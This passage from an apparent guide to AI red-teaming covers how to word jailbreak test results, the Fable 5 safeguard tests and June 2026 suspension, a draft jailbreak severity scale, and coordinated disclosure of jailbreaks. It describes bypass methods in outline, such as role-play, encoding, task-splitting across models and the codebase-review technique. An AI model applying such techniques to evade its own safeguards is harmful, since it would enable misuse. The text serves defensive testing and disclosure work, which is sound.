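The template includes an entry for the strongest claim the test supports, which the team looks up in what Kaur calls a claims ladder. The table shows how many independent prompts must be run without a single success to support each claim. As before, the comparison is between a riskier model and one with half its harm rate.

| Claim | Riskier rate 1% | Riskier rate 0.1% | Riskier rate 0.01% |
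|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a known upper limit | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the riskier rate have at least halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with the riskier rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen at least tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen at least a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

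With 520 prompts, the team can make the first four claims about a harm that the riskier model would produce once in a hundred prompts. If that model's rate is 0.1 per cent or lower, the team can claim only the upper limit. The team doesn't know the true rate, so it has to state which column it is using and why.

These claims cover only prompts from the four classes. The same test supports much weaker claims about attack classes in general. If outcomes within a class have a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60 for a rate of 1 per cent against 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.07 for independent prompts. A ratio of 0.60 reduces the odds by less than half, so the team can make only the weakest claim.

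Showing that one version of a model is safer than another takes more data than setting an upper limit on one version's harm rate. The claim "safer than the previous version" is common in release documents, but if the old version's harm rate was 1 per cent, a test with 520 prompts per version has only a 22.6 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Kaur calculates that an 80 per cent chance requires about 3,679 prompts per version.

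### Rewriting "the model is secure"

The team can now replace its sentence:

> From 2 to 8 March 2026 we sent 520 prepared chat messages, once each, to the 10 February version of the model, with the system prompt and filters in the annex. Each message used role-play, encoded text, translation or style instructions, with 130 of each kind. Our judge detects about 80 per cent of real successes and found none. If our messages were a fair sample of these four kinds, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate of such messages is 0.72 per cent. We did not test planted documents, conversations of several messages or attackers who revise their attacks, and we make no claim about them. This result expires on 8 June, or earlier if the system changes or a new attack works on it.

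Nobody will put that in a press release, so the team should also write the short version itself:

> None of 520 prepared chat messages got the February version to give forbidden help, though as many as one in 140 similar messages might. We did not test planted documents, long conversations or attackers who adapt.

If an editor cuts the second sentence, the first still contains the version, the number of messages, the kind of attack and the limit. Kaur thinks a laboratory should report the limit instead of merely noting that it saw no harmful output.

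"The testers did not break the model" is safer than "the testers could not break the model", which sounds like a property of the model rather than a result of the test. Changing "secure" to "largely secure" or "highly secure" doesn't help, because it still leaves out who attacked what.

Researchers can sometimes state most of a study's scope in a few lines. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) does so in its abstract, which reports that the study used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and that three judge models voted on every apparent success. The abstract also reports that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining weakness, while fixed attempts to disguise a request almost never worked.

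### The wording of a system card

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has many of the parts of a scope statement. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights but was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 has extra filters against misuse in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. When a filter flags a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

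For the cyber filters, Anthropic distinguished task-specific jailbreaks, which unblock one task, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all cyber tasks. The main results were:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5, final filters | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later some steps of longer attacks |
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
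| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with Fable's filters | Five days to adapt one method, about five on another | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final filters | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with harmful single questions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

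AISI and the unnamed partner both tested Fable 5 with single questions while its final filters were in place. AISI got answers within hours, and the partner got none. Both results can be true because the partner used jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI developed its own. If Anthropic had reported only "0% of harmful single-turn requests", readers would have been misled about what a skilled attacker could do.

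The public competition produced the largest number, but Anthropic acknowledged that the participants attacked a different model, had no API access for automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The attempts were also not independent trials, so we could infer almost nothing about the next determined attacker from a success rate of one in 50,000.

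Anthropic's own test had a form of positive control. The company chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure on Fable 5 would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The automated attacker completed 73 per cent of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57 per cent on Opus 4.8, and most of them on Opus 4.6, which had no filters to block cyber requests.

AISI's contribution is the most carefully worded passage. AISI described its findings as interim results from a short test. It also warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the number of hours AISI had spent, because it had needed time to adapt its methods to long tasks.

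Anthropic described breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" and expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The second claim is useful because it specifies the attackers' time and skill and could turn out to be wrong. But Anthropic did not define what withstanding an attack means. AISI had refuted the claim before publication if one answer to a forbidden question counts as a breach, but had not refuted it after more than two days if only a complete, reliable attack counts.

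### Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

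The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

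Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that testers had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours and that none had yet found a universal jailbreak. In the same weeks, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) gave a very different account of the model's security, reporting that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

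Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is consistent with the Amazon report. The report showed that at least one jailbreak works on the model, which would be true even if no universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic had already reported some jailbreaks on the day of the release, including AISI's, so the bypass was news only to readers who had taken "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak".

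Each sentence still lacks something a reader needs. "Bypassed within days" leaves out what the model did after the bypass and whether the method works on other tasks. "Thousands of hours" combines the work of government testers, private companies and Anthropic's own staff, who used different methods and had different levels of access. If the total includes the public competition, about a thousand of those hours went into attacking Opus 4.8.

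In its statement, Anthropic also goes beyond its published evidence by claiming that the tests showed Fable's safeguards to be much more effective than those of "any previously deployed model". The figures in the system card compare Fable 5 only with Anthropic's own models. The unnamed partner ranked Fable 5 first among all the models it had tested, but the card names only two of them, both from Anthropic.

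Whether testers had found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests. FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, among other things, so it might be universal by either definition. It would not be universal by Anthropic's, which requires a jailbreak to work on most or all cyber tasks, including long ones. In the findings that Anthropic published, AISI didn't say whether the jailbreak was universal.

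Anthropic's use of the word "jailbreak" changed. After a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. By 30 June, Anthropic was using "minor jailbreak" for a bypass that reaches only requests very unlikely to be harmful, which would not count as a jailbreak under the definition it gave SecurityWeek.

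### What the bypass added

The more important dispute was about what an attacker would have gained. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company tested other models later that month. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

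The government took the matter more seriously. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and people at several companies besides Amazon had also jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, considered the severity unresolved.

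Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer, because its newest product was off the market. It also ran the comparison with weaker models itself and published no prompts or transcripts that would let others repeat it. But Amazon and the government had the original report and could have contradicted a false account of it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary, and it is more about the safeguards in general than about what this bypass added.

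The end of the restrictions doesn't show whether the bypass was serious. Officials may have accepted that it added little, or they may have considered it serious and been satisfied with the new filter.

If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, it shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have obtained from a weaker model. Others might still obtain more with the same technique. A few easy vulnerabilities are a minimum for what the bypass can do, just as a tester's best attack is a minimum for what attackers can do. To learn whether the bypass can do more, someone would have to try it on flaws that only a model of Fable 5's strength can find. Anthropic stated that the technique had not exposed abilities at that level, but it described no such test.

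The new filter's success rate also needs a scope statement. Anthropic wrote that the filter blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic was honest in limiting the claim to one technique, but it did not say how many cases it tested or how it chose them. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though Anthropic says that what gets through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also does not measure how well the filter handles reworded versions of the technique, which is why CNAS wants the government to reproduce "the attack and its variants" when someone reports a jailbreak.

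A suitably limited version of the finding might read: "Amazon researchers got Fable 5, as released on 9 June, to find several software vulnerabilities and write one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic says weaker models can do the same. Nobody has published how often the technique worked or whether it works on harder targets."

### A draft scale for severity

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale with which developers and governments could describe such findings in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

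- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

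The sum of the four scores determines the provisional level. Evaluators may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is possible soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each step on an axis multiplies the risk by a similar factor, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but presents no data showing that a step in discoverability matters as much as a step in capability gain.

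Its worked examples concern Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects it, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating changes because the tools available to everyone else have changed. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the evaluators used for comparison.

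Under the rule about capability gain, the rating depends heavily on whether a bypass adds any capability, which was the question in dispute in June. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the bypass would presumably be CJS-0 and nobody would score the other axes. Officials who thought the gain was small but real would have to score all four. Anthropic has therefore drafted a scale on which its own main argument about its own model decides the outcome.

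The principle is reasonable, because blocking an answer protects few people if attackers can get it from another model. CNAS likewise gives a low rating to capabilities that are already available. But under this principle, a developer's jailbreaks count as less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. If all developers measure themselves against one another, capabilities could become widely available without anyone recording a serious jailbreak.

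CNAS proposes four axes of its own, which overlap with Anthropic's:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work in long conversations and on tasks with many steps? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
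| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

A rating for depth would have helped describe AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked well on single questions but unreliably on long tasks. CNAS also disagrees about who should rate jailbreaks. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tries it on models from several developers and assesses its severity.

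The scale has already changed how Anthropic words its results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, mainly claims that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". The card's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find, easy to use and very helpful to attackers. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might fall short of that level, so the new claim could be true even if "no universal jailbreak" were false. Results from two outside testers support more specific statements. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, and Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 harmful or borderline queries.

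The definition of a forbidden answer had also changed. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user and to write inputs that demonstrate them, so most of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 in June would probably not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1. A fair comparison of the number of jailbreaks for the two models has to account for this change.

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into harmless-looking requests, each of which the rules allowed. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied critical steps. Anthropic writes that the testers obtained no complete exploit "using Fable 5.1 alone". This is accurate, but a real attacker could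 use both models. Measuring what Fable 5.1 contributed would require giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable 5.1's help. Anthropic expects that the results would be comparable, but does not report having run this test.

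## How to report a flaw to providers before publication

Even a carefully worded finding can do harm if attackers read it before anyone has fixed the flaw. The team whose 521st prompt worked in 7 of 20 tries has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before publishing. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo.

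### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web shop's software lets customers see one another's addresses. She sends the software company the steps that trigger the flaw and suggests a date for publication. The company uses the steps to confirm the flaw, then sends a patch to the shops that use its software. On the publication date, the researcher or the company publishes an advisory. It often includes an identifier from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone who discusses the flaw means the same one.

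A coordinator can help when a flaw affects many companies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe coordinated disclosure as a compromise that researchers and software vendors reached after a long struggle. They see its main advantage as preventing any single vendor from keeping a finding secret forever.

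The length of the embargo varies. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) gives 14 days as the longest embargo for flaws reported to such lists, but mentions 90 days for reports to the software's maintainers.

This process works best if the flaw has one owner, the owner can reproduce it, a patch removes it, and publication is safe after a certain date. All four assumptions are doubtful for language models.

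### Where the assumptions fail for models

When products from several companies contain the same faulty software component, a coordinator can trace which companies use it. But an attack on a language model may work on products from companies that share no code. Longpre and Appel (2025) call such flaws "transferable" in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition found many when they replayed successful attacks against 19 models.

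Responsibility can also be unclear within one product. The recipe site's owner wrote the system prompt, another company trained the model, and a third may run the model. The team can narrow this down by sending its attack prompt to the model without the site's instructions. If the attack still works, both the model's developer and the site's owner need to know about it.

An embargo is harder to agree on when several providers need time for a fix. Suppose six providers each have an 80 per cent chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, independently of one another. The chance that all six finish on time is only 26 per cent. If the team waits for all of them, it cannot publish until the slowest has finished. If one provider publishes early, attackers could use the flaw against any of the other five that have not yet fixed it.

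Reproducing the flaw is harder too. The steps in a software report often work every time, but a model may refuse a prompt it answered a minute earlier. If the 521st prompt succeeds 35 per cent of the time, an engineer who tries it once has a 65 per cent chance of seeing a refusal, and may close the report. Seven tries would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports on a model's outputs include how often the undesirable output appears. The provider may also change the model while its engineers are still checking.

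A provider's fix may be only partial. A software patch can remove the faulty lines of code, but a model's developer usually has to retrain the model, edit the system prompt or add a filter. Any of these may block one wording of the attack but miss others, or only make the attack less likely to succeed, so that an attacker needs more tries. Unlike software vendors, though, providers can fix a model on their own servers for all customers at once, without waiting for anyone to install a patch.

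That advantage disappears with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use, but their owners are usually the potential victims and have a reason to update. Someone who wants to jailbreak a model has a reason to keep the vulnerable version. We therefore can't assume that a jailbreak of an open-weight model will be safe to publish after a certain date. That assumption is more reasonable for prompt injection, because a recruiter who runs an open-weight model wants protection from doctored CVs.

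If a jailbroken model wrote usable instructions for a weapon, the transcript remains just as dangerous after the provider fixes the flaw.

### How many vendors accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36 per cent). Only 8 per cent of model providers had no channel, compared with 68 per cent of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the companies that build the best-known models. Of the vendors with a channel, 21 gave only a contact address or similar, without a formal process.

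Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The next table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded particular flaws.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
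| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The shares here are calculated from the counts because Piao and colleagues give two different percentages each for harmful output and hallucination. The 27 per cent for jailbreaks is based on 11 vendors, so one vendor changing its policy would move it to 18 or 36 per cent. Only three of the 264 vendors, about 1 per cent, explicitly accepted reports of jailbreaks, but others might still act on one. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

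The vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws overlap with the failed assumptions above. Five vendors cited poor reproducibility, and two said they could not patch such flaws. Others said the behaviour was expected or that it had no measurable effect on security.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and all three companies have opened new programmes since. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. An injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time. One that works 35 per cent of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who tried it on three users would have a 73 per cent chance of hijacking at least one agent.

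That programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, and researchers must apply to join them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications for three weeks and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

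Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Researchers may also publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They are not paid for their reports.

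Anthropic has a programme that pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, but they must apply to join. It covers only attacks on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful requests and answers. HackerOne's 2024 announcement, *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, also invited anyone to report safety problems by email. But two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave see no safe way to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons outside the paid programmes.

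Google announced an AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek reported that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues do not qualify. A later survey describes a somewhat wider scope that includes three of Google's four categories of prompt attack. By both accounts, the program excludes flaws that only make a model produce forbidden content, but users can report these flaws through other channels.

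| Provider | Route open to anyone | Route for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty for hijacked agents and other abuse risks | Private campaigns by application |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty for technical flaws | Open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; paid programme by application for attacks on its classifiers |
| Google | Reward programme for security and abuse flaws in AI products | Feedback and legal forms inside the products |

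Reporting routes change, so anyone who finds a flaw should check the provider's current page before sending anything sensitive. Anthropic, for example, has closed an older disclosure programme and sends its reporters to the bug bounty.

### Confidentiality, grading and silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these channels protect the companies better than they protect the public. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. Their work gives them relevant experience and an interest in better terms for testers.

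They first object to non-disclosure agreements. They quote OpenAI's rule that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA", and report that Anthropic's paid programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may then be unable to warn others whose models it also works on. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, however, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each organisation separately.

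Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty has milder terms. It supports a researcher's right to publish but asks the researcher to stay silent until Anthropic gives written confirmation, so the company decides when the embargo ends. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch is released. An outside researcher could reasonably ask Anthropic for a date too, though a jailbreak may take longer to fix than a software fault.

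The second objection is that companies grade the reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. Anthropic's paid programme uses an internal rubric to grade the detail and accuracy of the model's answers. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic's published draft of a severity scale doesn't remove that incentive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public rubrics, an independent appeal, and published counts of the cases in which a company overruled the expert.

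They also describe reports that got no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, using the address that the company's bounty programme gives for model issues. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Piao and colleagues mention an older case that suggests the problem is not limited to one company. Boucher and colleagues told several providers of commercial language software that a hidden change in a text's encoding could manipulate their models, and most did not implement a fix at the time.

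Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because plaintiffs could use a company's record of a risk to prove negligence. They cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's testimony for a bill to limit developers' liability, though OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. This evidence shows that developers worry about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. Having too few staff to read reports would explain the silence equally well.

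### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google does not think a reward programme is the right format for problems with a model's content. It says that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

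FAR.AI's discovery of hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 gives Google's position some support, because a company that paid for each one could spend a lot of money without making its model much safer. But the argument about the user's own session holds only if the user is the one harmed. Someone who obtains weapon instructions in a private chat can harm people who have never used the product.

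Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic had a filter against the technique in the Amazon report ready within about three weeks, so at least a narrow fix can be quick. The main weakness of Google's argument is that it concerns only payment. A company can refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still give finders a secure way to submit them and reply to those who do. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they found no place to describe a method of attack and got no acknowledgement.

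### One report for many recipients

Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a standard AI flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The report would identify the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. The centre would pass the report to everyone affected, including hosting services and application makers. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the embargo and handle extension requests.

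In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built part of this system. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, because the same model may run on a website, through an API or inside another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text. Eight of the 12 systems involved some coordination with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

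FLARE-AI is a web form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It produces a standard report that software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter names. Reporters can send the report to several organisations at once, or download it and submit it themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But when they launched the demo in July, only a few organisations received reports through it. A reporter who assumes that every selected company has received the report could start an embargo that some of them don't know about.

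CERT/CC is among the recipients of FLARE-AI reports. Its experts will review them and, where they see reason to, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes about the flaw. This complements FLARE-AI, which doesn't keep the reports centrally. Attackers therefore can't steal every unfixed flaw at once, but someone else has to track the deadline and follow up with companies that don't reply.

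Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify submitters' identities, grade every report on the same scale, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and help researchers publish after a limited embargo. It would also pay rewards and publish how long each company takes to fix its flaws. Developers would fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse would depend partly on the companies it assesses. Its rules would have to let it publish over a company's objection. Otherwise, a company could still delay publication indefinitely.

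CNAS proposes a process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would rate jailbreaks, share reports across the US government and authorise publication. Officials have better access to classified information about threats than a private body would, and companies would find officials harder to ignore. But researchers may wait as long for an intelligence agency's permission to publish as they would for a company's. Foreign researchers and providers might also hesitate to report unfixed flaws to a US intelligence agency.

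### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testers can break a provider's terms of service before they report anything, because many providers forbid attempts to obtain harmful output. Longpre and Appel note that terms against "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can also deter research. They ask providers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that the researchers broke the testing rules.

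Such promises are still uncommon. Piao and colleagues found them in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI vulnerabilities and 18 per cent of the others. Since 168 of the 264 vendors had a policy or contact channel, only about one vendor in five made such a promise. Even a safe harbour promise may not protect jailbreakers, because it may cover only research within the programme's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is one reason some researchers don't report jailbreaks.

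A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so a team that tests one prompt on six providers' models needs one from each. A safe harbour doesn't make illegal material legal either. If a model generates sexual images of children, possessing them or sending them as evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI has reporters state at the start whether a report involves such material and, if it does, directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

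Some researchers protect themselves by reporting anonymously, but only three of the 12 systems allowed it. An anonymous reporter may also be harder to reach with follow-up questions, which matters for a flaw that can be reproduced only some of the time.

### Reporting the 521st prompt

The team can report its prompt in eight steps:

1. Reproduce the result on a dated version. A second tester sends the prompt from a new account and records the version, settings, date and number of tries.

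2. Limit the harmful output. The testers stop each response as soon as it shows that the safeguard has failed. To learn whether the jailbreak is universal, they try it first on requests that the filter blocks but whose answers are harmless.

3. Find every affected provider. The team tries the prompt a few times on other companies' models, where their terms allow it, and tells all those affected on the same day. If the flaw appeared in an application, the team also tells the application's owner.

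4. Send the evidence with a scope statement. It includes the success count, the route through which the team reached the model, and whether anyone has already published the flaw. If the provider offers only a general inbox, the team describes the problem there and asks for a secure way to send the prompt.

5. Agree an embargo with an end date. The team reports on 10 March and proposes 90 days, until 8 June, with an extension only if the provider can show progress on a fix. If a provider hasn't replied after two weeks, the team takes the case to CERT/CC.

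6. Retest the fix. If the prompt now fails in 20 of 20 tries, its success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 failures, so the team asks the provider to run the larger test and share the counts. It also tries reworded versions of the prompt.

7. Decide what to withhold.

8. Publish the finding with the dates of each report, reply and fix.

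For the last step, the team might write:

> On 9 March 2026 one prompt got forbidden help from the 10 February version of the model in 7 of 20 tries. On 10 March we told its developer and two other companies whose models were affected. The developer replied on 12 March and added a filter on 20 April. On 8 June the prompt failed in all 20 tries, and ten reworded versions, each tried once, also failed. One of the other companies never replied. We are withholding the prompt because it still works on that company's open-weight model.

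With such a timeline, readers can judge the provider's response as well as the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave set a partial precedent when they published the SpaceXAI case nine or ten months after the report. They named the company, the month, the channel and the kind of evidence, and left out the prompt. They also left out the model's version and the success rate, so readers can't tell how reliable the jailbreak was, and they don't say whether it still works. Their account is also one-sided because it includes no response from SpaceXAI.

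### What to withhold

The team can publish some details and withhold others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, provided researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The table applies this principle to each part of a finding.

| Part of the finding | During the embargo | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
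| Existence of the flaw and the affected product | Publish only if users can act on the warning | Publish |
| Version, dates and success rate | Send to providers | Publish |
| General method | Send to providers | Publish if the fix also stops reworded attacks |
| Exact prompt | Send to providers through a secure channel | Withhold while it works on any widely available model that could do serious harm |
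| Harmful output | Send redacted samples if the provider needs them | Withhold |

If the team withholds the prompt, other researchers can't check the finding. The team can partly address this by giving the prompt to an independent body such as AISI, which could reproduce the attack and confirm the success rate. It can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the prompt. Nobody can practically recover a long, unpredictable prompt from its hash, but anyone who later receives the prompt can check that it is the one the team had in March.

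How much to withhold also depends on what the attack does. Researchers can publish a prompt in full if it only makes a recipe chatbot write a history essay, but caution is worth the drawbacks if the prompt could help someone attack people or computers.

### When to publish without a fix

The strongest argument for an embargo is that immediate publication gives the prompt to every attacker at once. But attackers may find it anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance each week that someone else discovers the flaw and misuses it. The chance that this has happened would be about 10 per cent after two weeks and about 49 per cent after a 90-day embargo. A long embargo therefore makes sense only if someone uses the time to work on a fix.

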